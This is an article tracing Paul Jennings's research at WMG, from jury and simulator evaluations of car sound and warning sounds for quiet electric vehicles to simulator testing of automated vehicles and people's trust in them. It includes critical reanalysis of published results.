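# Paul Jennings of WMG: a career from car sound to automated vehicle safety

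## Joining WMG and measuring how cars should sound, 1992 to 2010

Paul Jennings is a physicist who has worked since 1992 at WMG, an applied engineering department of the University of Warwick in England. As of August 2026, he was its Pro-Dean (Director) Research. He first studied how people judge the sound of cars, then warning sounds for quiet electric vehicles, and later the testing of automated vehicles and people's trust in them.

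The university founded WMG, short for Warwick Manufacturing Group, in 1980 to do research and teaching with industry. In *Five week focus on Education*, an admiring profile for the recruitment firm Berwick Partners based on an interview with Jennings, James (2020) described how the department works with companies. Projects start small so that partners and funders come to trust the researchers, then grow in scale and complexity. Jennings picks people for a project by expertise, whatever their department, and acts as go-between on publications and intellectual property, where a university and a company can easily want different things.

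Jennings began his career in the private sector and, according to James, believes this helps him understand what commercial partners need. By 2005 he was a Principal Research Fellow at WMG and led its work on car sound. His co-authors in that work included Garry Dunne of Jaguar and Roger Williams, who worked for the engineering firm MSX International and later for the consultancy Sound Evaluations.

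### The problem of sound quality

Car engineers group sound with vibration as NVH, short for noise, vibration and harshness. Much of their effort goes into removing noise, but *Car Buyers Say Silence Isn't Golden* (2005), the University of Warwick's press release on WMG's work, reported that many drivers disliked how quiet new cars had become. Carmakers wanted to put back some of the sound inside the car without making the car louder outside.

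Sound quality is how well a product's sound suits what listeners expect and like, not how loud it is. It matters commercially because people recognise some makes by ear. Singh gives Jaguar cars and Harley-Davidson motorcycles as examples in a 2016 doctoral thesis at WMG, *Understanding and Improving Methods for Exterior Sound Quality Evaluation*.

Acoustic measurements alone cannot show whether a customer will like how a car sounds. The most common measure is the sound level in dB(A), which is decibels weighted to reduce the low and high frequencies that people hear less well. Acousticians have added psychoacoustic measures, which follow perception more closely. Loudness, measured in sones, tracks how strong a sound seems. Sharpness rises with the share of high frequencies, and roughness reflects rapid fluctuation, between about 15 and 300 times a second. Altinsoy, Ferling and Jekosch (2010)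 argue in *The Semantic Space of Vehicle Sounds* that neither physical nor psychoacoustic measures give a general description of vehicle sound quality, because customers also judge by interpretation and expectation.

Engineers can design an exhaust or an engine mount to meet a numerical target, but it is hard to turn a goal such as "customers should find it sporty" into one. Someone has to find out which impressions matter, measure them in people, and work out which physical properties of the sound go with them.

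*Perception Modeling and Quantification of Sound Quality in Cabin* (2003) reports listening tests in the United States, Germany and Japan, in which impressions of interior sound fell into two main categories, luxury and sporty. People with different preferences agreed on which sounds were luxurious and which were sporty. The share who preferred a sporty acceleration sound was highest among the Japanese listeners, followed by the Americans and then the Germans. If these findings hold generally, a carmaker can describe a sound the same way to all its customers but choose a different target sound for each market.

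### How a jury evaluation works

The standard way to measure such impressions is a jury evaluation, in which a panel of people listens to sounds and rates or compares them. *Guidelines for Jury Evaluations of Automotive Sounds* (1999) served as a reference for engineers in the field and contains many rules of thumb from its four authors' own projects.

To start a typical test, engineers put a dummy head with a microphone in each ear into every car and record the same manoeuvre, such as full-throttle acceleration in second gear. Through suitable headphones, a listener hears roughly what a person in the seat would have heard. Listeners first hear a sample of the whole range of sounds. Singh explains that few people outside the industry know how all cars sound, so their ratings only make sense relative to the other sounds in the test.

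The listener then hears the sounds in random order and, after each one, rates it on a set of semantic scales, which are rows of numbers for rating particular qualities. The most useful form here is the semantic differential, which has opposite adjectives at its two ends, such as "weak" and "powerful", and a midpoint that means neither. On a scale that runs only from low to high "powerful", the bottom could mean either neutral or weak. The scales do not measure how reliable the ratings are, so the experimenter repeats some of the sounds and checks whether the listener gives them the same ratings.

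Paired comparison is the main alternative. The listener hears two sounds and picks one, which is the easiest task to do but the slowest way to run a test. With *n* sounds there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten recordings make 45 pairs and forty make 780, while the semantic method needs forty ratings per scale for forty recordings. Paired choices also give the order of the sounds but not the size of the gaps between them, which an engineer needs to relate ratings to decibels.

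The last stage links the jury's ratings to measurements. *Methodology for Jury Evaluation and Target Setting* (2024), a recent version of the procedure for the sounds of electromechanical parts in cars, uses regression to find which psychoacoustic measures correlate with the ratings. It combines those measures into a single preference index and derives a target for each measure from that index.

### A map with two axes

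Listeners can describe a car's sound with dozens of adjectives, many of which overlap. Researchers cut them down with principal component analysis. If *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the ratings on *k* adjective scales, the method finds the weighted sum *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ that varies most from sound to sound, with the overall size of the weights fixed. It then finds the sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Scales that rise and fall together, as "powerful" and "strong" might, end up in the same sum. If two sums capture most of the variation, the analyst can drop the rest.

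*Tools and techniques for understanding the fundamentals of automotive sound quality* (Jennings, Dunne and colleagues, 2010) describes the team's work, starting with the language people use for car sounds and a way to capture it briefly. The team arrived at two perceptual dimensions. In *Vehicle Sound Engineering*, a later popular retelling, the licensed appraiser Mureti names them as perceived power and refinement and says they came from tests with second-gear, full-throttle acceleration. The names fit the wider literature. Singh describes "powerful" and "pleasant" as the most widely used dimensions and reports that together they explained 70% of the variance in listeners' emotional ratings of car sounds.

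Each car is plotted as a point, using its ratings on the two dimensions as coordinates. A maker can plot its present models, its competitors' cars and the sound it wants for its next model, then see how far the design has to move and in which direction. Making a car sound more powerful but no less refined, for example, means moving it along one axis. According to Mureti, cars of the same brand tended to cluster together, and the jury techniques led to a new process for setting sound targets at Jaguar. The clustering suggests that the dimensions reflect part of what engineers mean by a brand's sound, but it does not show that buyers like a brand because of where its cars fall on the plot.

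### Replacing the jury with a neural network

Juries cost money and take time, and every new candidate sound needs another session. In *Using Neural Networks to Predict Customer Evaluation of Sounds* (2002), Jennings, Fry, Dunne and Williams proposed using a computer model instead of a jury. They also criticised existing methods for having no way to include customer expectations or brand requirements.

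A neural network of this kind is a formula with many adjustable weights. It uses objective measures of a sound to predict potential customers' subjective impression of it. To set the weights, a computer goes through examples with known measurements and listener ratings, changing the weights until the predictions are close to the ratings. An engineer can then measure a new sound and get a predicted rating without bringing listeners into the laboratory. Unlike a simple regression line, the network can represent a curved relation. For example, a little more roughness might make an engine sound sporty, but a lot more might make it sound broken.

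The 2002 abstract presents the approach as still in development and gives no accuracy figure. The idea had precedents. In 1997, Fish's *Evaluation of Neural Networks as a Technique for Correlating Vehicle Noise* described a model of interior noise that took account of overall level, spectral balance and high-frequency content. To account for disagreement among listeners, which an average would have hidden, the model predicted the probability that people would prefer a sound, with a level of confidence.

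A comparable network from the same decade still needed a jury at the start, to supply the ratings it was trained on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Objective Evaluation for the Passenger Car During Acceleration*, had 21 people rate interior sounds for booming and rumbling, trained a network on the ratings, and tested its outputs on sounds from sixteen cars. Anyone who uses such a network has to assume that new sounds resemble those in the training set and that new customers resemble the people who rated them. More than twenty years after the Warwick proposal, networks have still not fully replaced juries. Quoniam-Barre (2025), in *Assessing Annoyance in Automotive Seat Adjustments*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, notes that the industry typically relies on juries, calls them time-consuming, and compares regression with neural networks as ways to predict their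 ratings.

### From the listening room to the driving seat

A recording of a car at full throttle in second gear is easy to repeat, but few people drive that way for long. In the 2010 paper, Jennings and colleagues give several reasons for moving beyond fixed sounds. What drivers see and the vibration they feel affect how the car sounds to them. Drivers are also occupied with driving, and they hear the car's full range of sounds, while a jury hears one prepared extract.

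By July 2005 WMG and Sound and Vibration Technology, a company in Bedfordshire, had a simulator that people could drive, built into the frame of a car. Customers and engineers used it to compare sounds from a range of cars and say which they preferred. The University of Warwick reported that preferred sounds varied widely among drivers of different classes of car. Its press release does not give the number of drivers or the sounds each group chose, so the finding supports setting different targets for different kinds of car but does not show what those targets should be. The release also raised the danger that silent electric cars might pose to pedestrians, which Jennings studied next.

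The main attraction for manufacturers was being able to hear a new model before a physical prototype existed, which was impossible under the older process. *Using an Interactive NVH Simulator for Target Setting and Concept Evaluation* (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2005) describes a simulator that reproduced sound and vibration from measurements on real cars, computer predictions, or a mixture of the two. In two projects early in a new vehicle programme, engineers and managers with no NVH expertise helped choose a target sound or the most cost-effective design.

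Dunne, Williams and Allman-Ward (2007) applied the method on a larger scale, with fourteen target sounds and twenty-six existing cars, including some from competitors. They built a drivable simulation of each car from a minimum of existing data. Because they used so little data, people could drive each simulated car freely only within part of its real operating range.

In *Using an Interactive NVH Simulator to Understand Driver Behaviour during Sound Evaluations*, Giudice, Jennings and colleagues (2007) also used the simulator to study how people drove while judging a sound and which elements of the sound influenced them most. Driving style matters because it changes what people hear. Someone who accelerates hard hears the engine at high speed, while someone who cruises may never hear it, so their ratings can differ even when their tastes agree. The method could also compare NVH engineers,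 company decision-makers and ordinary customers. Williams, Allman-Ward and colleagues, including Jennings (2007), likewise treated how assessors drove as part of the evidence in *Using an Interactive NVH Simulator to Capture and Understand Customer Opinions*.

### What a simulator jury can tell a car maker

The simulator's main advantage is control over the test conditions. On a real road, the traffic, weather and background noise change from one run to the next, and listeners have to remember one car while getting into another. A simulator switches between cars in moments and keeps everything else the same.

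It can also hide the car's brand. Van de Ponseele, in *Recent advances in sound quality*, warns that tests in real cars suffer from an "enormous brand influence bias", because people see and touch the car and score their favourites differently, partly without knowing it. In an experiment published in 2011, Jennings, Giudice, Dunne and three colleagues tested the effect of the name alone. Participants heard sounds from two competing makers, along with control sounds. Before each sound, they received the correct company name, the wrong name or no name. The name made no difference to their appraisals.

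This result is reassuring for listening tests in which the maker's identity is hard to conceal. However, it covers only similarly high-performing cars from the same market segment, and the researchers thought that identity could matter more when people compare cars from opposite ends of the performance range. It also does not contradict Van de Ponseele, because reading a company's name before hearing a recording is a much weaker experience than sitting in its car.

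Tighter control makes a listening test less realistic. Singh, writing about sounds heard from outside a vehicle, points out that a laboratory listener gives one sound full attention, while a person on a street divides attention among many things, which can change the judgement. Drivers' attention is similarly divided. Preferences also depend on driving conditions. Lewis (2003), in *Evaluation of Engine Sounds of a Vehicle*, had jurors compare sounds in a simulator and then drive a real car in daytime while an active noise control system altered its engine sound. They preferred harmonic sounds for daytime driving and quieter ones for night or bad weather. A single preference score from one simulated drive would average out this difference or miss it.

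A simulator jury's ratings are therefore good evidence of which sounds people find more powerful or more refined, and fair evidence of which they like under test conditions. They are weak evidence about sales, because buyers also weigh price, looks and running costs, and live with the sound for years after a first impression of a few minutes.

By 2009 engineers had begun to take the simulator onto the road. *How Advances in On-Road NVH Simulator Technology Have Enabled Firm Targets* (2009) describes a system that let people judge the sound of a virtual vehicle while they drove a real one. Drivers had to pay attention to a real road, and experimenters again had to cope with traffic and weather they could not reproduce.

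## Warning sounds for quiet electric vehicles, 2010 to 2016

For years the group had helped carmakers refine engine sound for drivers. Electric cars have almost no engine sound, and the people who most need to hear them are outside the car, so the group now had to ask what sound to add.

Singh, whose 2016 thesis Jennings supervised with Sarah Payne and James Mackrill, cites measurements in which electric cars, and hybrids running on electricity, were 3 to 20 dB(A) quieter than similar conventional cars below 20 km/h. At higher speeds tyre noise dominates and the gap closes. Organisations for blind people had warned of the danger from quiet cars since 1996, because blind pedestrians use traffic sound to decide when to cross and to keep a straight line while crossing.

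Accident figures supported the worry, though less firmly than they seemed to. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration studied crashes in 12 states from 2000 to 2007. Among cars that crashed during the low-speed manoeuvres where hybrids did worst, such as turning and reversing, 1.4% of hybrids had hit a pedestrian, compared with 0.7% of conventional cars. But these are shares of all crashes, so the hybrid figure also rises if hybrids have fewer crashes of other kinds. In British records for 2005 to 2008, which Singh also gives, the comparison depended on the measure used. Pedestrian collisions made up 12% of accidents for hybrid and electric vehicles and 9% for conventional ones, yet both groups hit 5.7 pedestrians per 10,000 registered vehicles.

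### ELVIN, the van with a day job

In September 2010 a small green electric van called ELVIN (Electric Vehicle with Interactive Noise) began playing trial sounds on the Warwick campus. Jennings, by then a professor, was the lead researcher, according to the University of Warwick's press release of 20 September 2010, *Researchers help make silent electric vehicles safer but UFO reports could rise*. WMG's partners were the Danish company EC Tunes and NoViSim, a Hertfordshire firm that made software for designing and testing car sounds. The team planned to ask people who heard the van, including groups representing people with limited sight, whether each sound worked as a warning or was just annoying.

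Jennings pointed out that people can tell from a vehicle's sound not only that it is there, but also where it is, what type it is, and whether it is stopping or accelerating. He thought the obvious solution was to add suitable sounds, but he did not want to lose "the potential benefits of reduced annoyance from traffic noise".

The van made deliveries, so it went in and out of car parks and pedestrian areas where people had predicted accidents. Jennings told the American radio programme The World that this meant the team was "not doing anything artificial". The programme's *Adding Sounds to the Silence of Electric Cars* (2011) describes how the researchers first tried sounds in the laboratory, from fairly ordinary car noises to something like a cartoon flying saucer, and then put them on the van.

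NoViSim had also built a computer model of the town of Hitchin that a user could walk through as a pedestrian. Mark Allman-Ward of NoViSim used it to show that one car with the flying-saucer sound was easy to notice, but a queue of them at a traffic light was unbearable. Imitating an engine was not a simple alternative, because engine sound is complex and needs more expensive hardware to reproduce. Jennings also worried that warnings might work less well if every driver could choose a personal one.

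Both accounts date from while the trials were under way and give no ratings of the sounds. The numbers come from later laboratory work.

### Fifteen sounds at a simulated crossroads

In *Detection and emotional evaluation of an electric vehicle’s exterior sound*, Singh, Payne and Jennings (2013) tested 15 sounds on 31 staff and students at Warwick. They used the Exterior Sound Simulator, a tool from the acoustics company Brüel & Kjær that simulates what a pedestrian would see and hear in a virtual town.

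Each participant sat inside a ring of eight loudspeakers, facing three screens. The scene moved along a pavement for ten seconds and stopped at a crossroads without traffic lights, where buildings hid the side road. An electric car then approached from the left or right at 10 mph. It appeared on screen 21.4, 29.7 or 36.6 seconds after the start, so participants could not learn when to expect it. A recording from a quiet car park played in the background at 42 dB(A), and the car's sounds ranged from 48 to 61 dB(A).

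Participants moved a slider on a tablet as soon as they noticed the car. They then rated how powerful and how pleasant it sounded on seven-point semantic scales. Everyone heard each sound twice, once from each side.

The safety measure was detection time, the number of seconds between a participant noticing the car and the car appearing on screen, so longer times are safer. At 10 mph a car travels about 4.5 metres a second, so a car noticed 15 seconds ahead is about 67 metres from the point where it comes into view, and one noticed 1.6 seconds ahead is only about 7 metres from it. The table gives the results for eight of the sounds, with the descriptions from Singh's thesis.

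| Sound | Level, dB(A) | Detection time, seconds | Pleasant, 1 to 7 | Powerful, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, like a spaceship | 60 | 32.08 | 1.97 | 5.28 |
| 5, a melody | 61 | 17.60 | 3.38 | 4.58 |
| 3, choral | 55 | 15.09 | 4.23 | 4.58 |
| 6, a melody | 52 | 14.99 | 4.93 | 3.33 |
| 9, low friction sound | 51 | 11.44 | 4.73 | 2.83 |
| 13, sports engine | 57 | 5.52 | 2.88 | 5.30 |
| 10, idling engine | 51 | 3.04 | 3.85 | 4.17 |
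| 4, clear tone | 48 | 1.60 | 3.65 | 3.40 |

Sound 12 gave the most warning and was the least pleasant of the 15 sounds. Sound 6 was the most pleasant and 8 dB(A) quieter than Sound 12, but still gave about 15 seconds of warning. It looks like the best compromise, but a carmaker probably could not use it. Singh, Payne and Jennings (2014) note in *Toward a Methodology for Assessing Electric Vehicle Exterior Sounds* that the Japanese and United Nations Economic Commission for Europe guidelines both prohibit melodious sounds. Sound 9 was almost as pleasant as Sound 6 and gave more than 11 seconds of warning.

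The three arrival times average 29.2 seconds, so even someone who moved the slider at the very start of every trial could not average the 32.08 seconds reported for sound 12. Either that figure is wrong or the arrival times for that sound were not balanced, although the 2013 paper states that they were. Sound 12 may well have been the easiest to notice, but its exact lead is not reliable.

### Did loudness matter, and did safety cost pleasantness?

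In 2013 Singh and colleagues stressed that sound level does not always predict detection. The sports engine was 5 dB(A) louder than sound 6 but gave about a third as much warning, so a designer who went by level alone would misjudge some sounds badly. Louder sounds did usually give more warning. Across all 15 means, level and detection time have a correlation of 0.65, which means level accounts for about 43% of the variation between sounds. Leaving out the doubtful sound 12 lowers the correlation to 0.55, which is still substantial. Singh reported the 0.65 in the thesis, where level was the only one of four acoustic measures with a statistically significant link to detection.

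One likely reason is that a level in dB(A) ignores how much background noise masks a sound. *Partial loudness* measures how loud a sound seems with that noise present. In listening tests for *Predicting Detectability and Annoyance of EV Warning Sounds Using Partial Loudness* (2016), it predicted the detection of steady warning sounds better than the signal-to-noise ratio did, though changing sounds remained harder to predict.

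The 2013 paper also concluded that detection and emotional ratings are probably independent. Detection time and pleasantness had a correlation of −0.36, which was not statistically significant, but with only 15 sounds this is weak evidence either way. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.73, a strong trade-off, to 0.19, a slight tendency for pleasant sounds to be easier to notice. The correlation is also negative only because of sound 12, and without that sound it is 0.19.

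The paper also describes safety and brand image as competing issues, which is hard to reconcile with independence. If the two were independent, a designer could improve one without harming the other. In the thesis, Singh came closer to this view, writing that they need not compete because people could both like a sound and notice it quickly.

The detection times probably make all the sounds seem easier to detect than they would be in real life. Participants had heard clips of them beforehand, and the researchers told them not to consider whether a sound seemed to come from a car. Even so, 21 of the 31 moved the slider more than once in at least one trial, and some said they had confused the car with background noise. Some also said they would not have recognised certain sounds as a vehicle in real life.

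People were also slower to notice the car the longer they waited for it. The average warning fell from 14.0 seconds for the earliest arrival to 8.3 seconds for the latest, which Singh attributes to fading attention and fatigue. Many laboratory tests start the car's sound immediately and always have the car pass at the same time, so they may overstate how early a pedestrian would notice it.

### Checking the simulator against the road

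A simulator is useful here only if people respond to it roughly as they would on a street. Singh tested this with 14 people and three similar sounds from an electric car manufacturer. Participants stood at a residential junction on campus while a real electric car drove past at about 12 mph. Two months later they judged the same sounds in the simulator, against background noise recorded during their own outdoor session.

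They noticed the car at an average distance of 47 metres on the road but only 32 metres in the simulator. They also found the sounds easier to recognise as a vehicle outdoors, with a mean rating of 4.49 out of 7 against 3.78. Ratings of power hardly differed, at 3.51 and 3.58. Pleasantness averaged 4.70 on the road and 3.92 in the simulator, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.077).

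Singh concluded that the simulator accurately predicts how powerful and pleasant people find a car on the road. The evidence is fair for power but weak for pleasantness. The gap between simulator and road for pleasantness was not statistically significant, but it was slightly larger than the gap for recognition, which was significant. With only fourteen participants, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the simulator matches the road.

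Singh also argued that the simulator gave the right order of sounds, even if the distances were wrong. This holds for recognition. For detection, the averages in the thesis's appendix support it only for the top sound. Sound 2 had the longest detection distance in both settings, at 53 metres on the road and 40 in the simulator. Sound 1 had a longer distance than sound 3 on the road, at 49 metres against 41, but a shorter one in the simulator, at 25 against 31. This reversal could be due to chance, since those two sounds did not differ significantly overall.

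The thesis attributes the 15-metre gap mainly to random errors outdoors, such as a driver straying from 12 mph or a researcher pressing a buzzer late. Random errors would scatter the results, but they would not shift the average so far in one direction. Consistently pressing the buzzer late could shift it, but at 12 mph the delay would have to be nearly three seconds every time. Every participant also did the road test first, so the order of the sessions could have contributed to the gap.

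The practical case for the simulator is stronger. Seven trials took each person 8 minutes indoors and 30 to 45 minutes outdoors, where passing traffic, a flat tyre and charging trouble caused delays. The simulator is therefore a sensible way to narrow a long list of candidate sounds before a road test. Letting people walk freely around the virtual town was less successful. In an earlier trial, eight people took such different routes that Singh could not compare their results, and two failed to reach the car in time.

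Three participants in the comparison said they had heard one sound early but waited to respond until they were sure it was a vehicle. Their comments support Jennings's worry about personal warning sounds, because people can hear an unfamiliar noise well before they know what it means.

None of these experiments measured his other concern, the effect on quiet streets. Singh left the combined sound of many electric cars to future work. Researchers have since used similar methods to study annoyance directly. In *Psychoacoustic assessment of synthetic sounds for electric vehicles* (2025), participants in virtual reality rated how annoying they found exterior vehicle sounds on an 11-point scale.

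### What the law now requires

In Britain, all new types of electric and hybrid vehicle have needed an Acoustic Vehicle Alerting System since July 2019, as the University of Leeds' *EVs just as safe for pedestrians* explains. The system makes a sound when the vehicle is reversing or travelling below 20 km/h, according to the design firm Pentagram's *Electric Car Sound Design*. The United States also requires electric vehicles to make a sound at low speed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EVs and hybrids twice as likely to hit pedestrians, study shows* (2024).

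None of these accounts credits the Warwick team. Japan issued guidelines in 2010, and by January 2011 the US Congress had ordered a safety standard, while ELVIN was still in trials.

It is unclear how much the sounds have helped. According to BMJ Group's *Risk greater in urban areas*, British casualty rates for 2013 to 2017, before the rule, suggested that electric and hybrid cars might be twice as likely as petrol and diesel cars to hit a pedestrian. The University of Leeds study found that electric vehicles posed no greater risk. Warning sounds could explain the difference, but so could changes in the cars, their drivers and where people drive them.

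### The electrification team

Jennings's work on electric vehicles at WMG went beyond sound, though little public information about it is available. As of August 2026, WMG's *Our People* page credits him with establishing teams in electrification, experiential engineering, and connected and automated mobility. It gives no dates or results for the electrification team. The same page credits David Greenwood, a specialist in vehicle propulsion, with establishing WMG's Energy Directorate, so not all of the department's energy research can be attributed to Jennings.

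## The move to automated vehicles: simulation and trust, up to 2018

An automated vehicle can do all the driving for a sustained period, at least under stated conditions. By early 2016, Jennings was also working on these vehicles. His group wanted to test them without putting anyone at risk, and to find out how people could come to trust them as much as they deserved and no more.

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, which SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines by how the driver and the system divide the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver still has to watch the road and supervise the system. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system can prompt a person to take over, so someone must stay ready to drive.

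A Level 4 system needs nobody on standby, so everyone on board is a passenger. It operates only in the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD), which might be a single company campus. If something fails, or if the vehicle is about to leave the ODD, the system brings the vehicle to a safe state. A Level 5 system has no such limit and can drive on any road a human driver could manage.

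It is unclear exactly when Jennings moved into this field, but he was leading WMG's intelligent vehicle research by July 2016 at the latest. In the University of Warwick's *WMG tests driverless pods with laser scan of Coventry roads* (3 February 2016), he described a driving simulator that WMG had "just installed", so planning must have started earlier. When WMG formally launched the simulator in July 2016 (Coventry Observer, *Adaptable vehicle simulator unveiled at University of Warwick*, 2016), the University of Warwick called him "WMG lead on intelligent vehicle research". By August 2018, according to TaaS News' *WMG* (2018), his Intelligent Vehicles team covered testing, wireless communications, cyber security, human factors and the monitoring of drivers' health.

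### The 3xD simulator

The name 3xD stands for "drive-in, driver-in-the-loop, multi-axis driving simulator". A driver is "in the loop" when the simulated world responds to the driver's actions. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, gave £3.2 million towards the simulator and industry gave £1 million, according to The Engineer's *UK team awarded £4.2m to develop world leading driving simulator*.

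The usual test car was the body of a Range Rover Evoque. It stood inside a cylindrical screen 8 metres across and 3 metres high, so a person in the car saw the simulated road in every direction. WMG built the roads from a laser (LiDAR) scan of 30 miles of real routes around Coventry. The scan also supplied the vibration people felt through the car. Engineers could drive in a different vehicle to test, and the design allowed them to cut off the GPS or 4G signal or stage a cyberattack.

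Much of this resembles the drivable sound simulators of a decade earlier, which also put a person in a car, kept the road the same from one run to the next and collected ratings. The University of Warwick lists experiential engineering, in which Jennings had established WMG's team, among the specialisms behind the intelligent vehicles research. This suggests that he carried the method over from sound, though he does not make the comparison in the announcements. His stated reason for using simulation, in Born to Engineer's *Driverless pods to be tested in scanned simulation of Coventry*, was that it could "take some of the risks out of real-world trials" and let engineers learn faster.

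### INTACT and the driverless pods

RDM Group, a Coventry company that made driverless pods, was an early user of the simulator. It was preparing to test the pods, which were small passenger vehicles, on the pavements of Milton Keynes. In February 2016, RDM and WMG launched a joint project called INTACT (Innovative Testing of Autonomous Control Techniques). According to a UK government booklet, the project was to last 24 months and had a budget of £1,085,228, about four-fifths of which came from public grants of £553,075 to RDM and £323,692 to WMG.

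The partners planned to choose the scenarios a pod should face, develop a cheaper control system for it, connect the pod to the simulator and test it there. Aurrigo and WMG (2018) describe the tests as closed-loop, meaning that the pod's control system reacts to the simulated street and its reaction changes what happens next, as it would outdoors. In a recording, the traffic would carry on regardless of what the pod did. RDM's chairman, David Keene, expected the simulator to help engineers decide where to put the pod's sensors.

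The known results are commercial. In *Driverless pods company close to taking poll position in a global race*, Aurrigo, RDM's successor, estimated that the work brought the pod to market two years sooner and cut its cost by 15%. Aurrigo does not explain how it reached either figure, and neither measures how safely the pod drove.

### Trust that fits the machine

Automation researchers call it disuse when people refuse to ride in a safe vehicle, so that it does little good, and misuse when people expect too much of a limited one, which is dangerous. Calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, avoids both.

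Jennings worked on trust in automated vehicles with three WMG colleagues, Siddartha Khastgir, Stewart Birrell and Gunwant Dhadyalla. In *Calibrating trust to increase the use of automated systems in a vehicle*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2016) treated knowledge as one of several influences on trust, alongside experience, workload and self-confidence. They distinguished static knowledge, which people learn about a system before using it, from real-time knowledge of what the system is doing. People also come to a system with preconceptions from advertising, the news and friends.

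Two years later, the same four researchers used the 3xD simulator to test whether static knowledge, in this case an explanation of what an automated car cannot do, makes people trust the car more or less (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018, *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*).

They recruited 56 people with full UK driving licences. Eight dropped out because of simulator sickness or technical faults, which left 48. Of these, 21 rode twice in a weak system that could handle one of five staged hazards, and 12 rode twice in a strong system that could handle four. The other 15, the control group, rode once in each.

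Each ride followed a simulated route around the Warwick campus at 10 to 30 mph and lasted about ten minutes if nothing went wrong. Safety experts from outside the team had chosen the hazards:

- A pedestrian suddenly turned into the car's path.
- The car accelerated towards a roundabout when it should have braked.
- Another vehicle pulled out from a side road.
- The car joined a roundabout although another vehicle had right of way.
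- Fog or rain kept the car from detecting traffic lights in time.

Participants sat in the front passenger seat and held a stop button. Pressing it made the car brake hard to a halt, and pressing it again let the car drive on. They could press it whenever they liked, so the researchers could see when each person lost confidence, rather than only how people responded to a scripted request to take over.

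Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so the team used a points game to create some sense of risk. Participants earned one point for every second of automated driving and 200 for stopping the car before a hazard it could not handle. They lost 200 points for a needless stop and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the ride.

Before the second ride, a researcher read a script to everyone except the control group. It explained why the car might fail, so that people could work out where else it might struggle. It described a cheap camera that lost accuracy in rain, fog or glare, and a Tesla crash in which the car had not detected a white lorry against a bright sky. It also pointed out that a person waiting at a zebra crossing has priority, but that a camera would register only a pedestrian with unknown intentions.

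### What changed after the explanation

At the end of each ride, participants rated two kinds of trust by marking a line across a box 100 millimetres wide. *Trust in* the system meant confidence that it would do what it was supposed to, while *trust with* the system meant knowing its limits and adapting to them. The researchers explained the difference using the example of a mobile phone. Someone who knows that calls drop out in one part of the house, and phones from another, has trust with the phone.

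| Average per ride | Weak system, before script | Weak system, after script | Strong system, before script | Strong system, after script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32.4% | 65.4% | 54.2% | 70.5% |
| Trust with the system | 49.2% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 59.7% |
| Needless stops | 0.47 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Crashes | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Trust "in" the system rose in both groups, and the overall increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.000002). In the weak group, 19 of 21 people gave a higher rating after the script. Trust "with" the system rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). Khastgir and colleagues attributed the smaller rise to the lack of real-time information, and some participants complained that the car gave no warnings.

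Behaviour changed most in the weak group. All 21 people crashed on the first ride, but only eight did on the second. Needless stops became more than five times as common. The weak system could handle only one of the staged hazards, so many of these stops must have happened during ordinary driving, unless people pressed the button repeatedly at the same hazard. In the study as a whole, most crashes happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all.

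In the strong group, neither change in behaviour was statistically significant. The average number of needless stops fell from 1.73 to 1.36 when one extreme value was excluded from each ride. With all 12 people included, the averages were 2.41 and 1.67 (*p* = 0.445). The paper gives both 0.58 and 0.50 for crashes on the first ride, a difference of one person.

### Informed safety, and the trouble with equal trust

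The four researchers used these results to propose *informed safety*, which means telling users the safety limits of an automated system, and how it works, so that they can calibrate their trust. Users could get this information before a journey, for instance in a virtual tour at the dealership, or during it, through the car's displays. The researchers intended it to lower trust that was too high as well as raise trust that was too low.

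The trust ratings do not fit this proposal well, because the scripted explanation seems to have made trust follow capability less closely. Before the explanation, people rated their trust in a car that failed at one hazard in five 21.8 points higher than their trust in one that failed at four in five. Afterwards, the gap was 5.1 points.

Khastgir and colleagues found the equal ratings encouraging because they suggested that knowledge could make up for limited capability. They drew on an older idea that a failure does little damage to trust if people can predict it. They also recognised that a manufacturer might misuse the finding by selling a poor system with a good explanation, and argued against this because needless stops had risen sharply in the weak group. They advised building a capable system and using knowledge to make up for its remaining limits.

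The wording of the question offers a further defence. Participants heard that trust in a system means it does "what it says on the box", and the script changed what they were told the car could do. Someone who has learned that a car cannot see in fog may fairly give it a high rating when it fails in fog as described. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) similarly treats the Warwick work as evidence that people adjust their trust to what they believe a system can do, and not only to what it can actually do. But this kind of rating measures whether the car met expectations. Researchers would need to observe people's behaviour to find out whether they rely on the car at the right moments.

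The behaviour is hard to interpret too, partly because of the points. Suppose a participant thinks the car has a probability *p* of failing at the hazard ahead and crashing. Ignoring the few seconds lost, pressing the button earns 200*p* − 200(1 − *p*) points on average, and doing nothing earns −10,000*p*. Pressing is better whenever *p* is above 200/10,400, or about 2%, so even a person who was 95% sure that the car would not crash should have stopped it to maximise their expected score. The researchers counted needless stops as a sign of distrust, but many could have been sensible choices by people who trusted the car a great deal. This would explain how trust and needless stops could rise together.

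Every first ride in the weak system ended early in a crash, which left less time for needless stops. All 21 people therefore gave their first trust rating just after crashing. On the second ride, 13 of them avoided a crash, and this alone might have raised their ratings.

The control group was meant to rule out such effects of experience, and its trust hardly changed between rides (*p* = 0.751). But the controls switched from one system to the other, while everyone else rode in the same system twice. No group rode twice in the weak system without hearing the script, so the study cannot separate the effect of the script from that of a second, better ride. The controls' ratings also showed no detectable difference between the weak and strong systems, although nobody had told them about either. People may therefore trust the two systems similarly even without an explanation, but a comparison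 with only 15 people is too small to settle this.

The participants' job was closer to supervising a Level 2 system, with a stop button in place of the pedals and steering wheel, than to riding as Level 4 passengers, as the study described them. A passenger in a Level 4 vehicle may request a stop but has no duty to watch for the vehicle's mistakes. SAE International bases a user's role on both the system's design and the instructions the user receives, and these participants had instructions to step in when the car could not cope.

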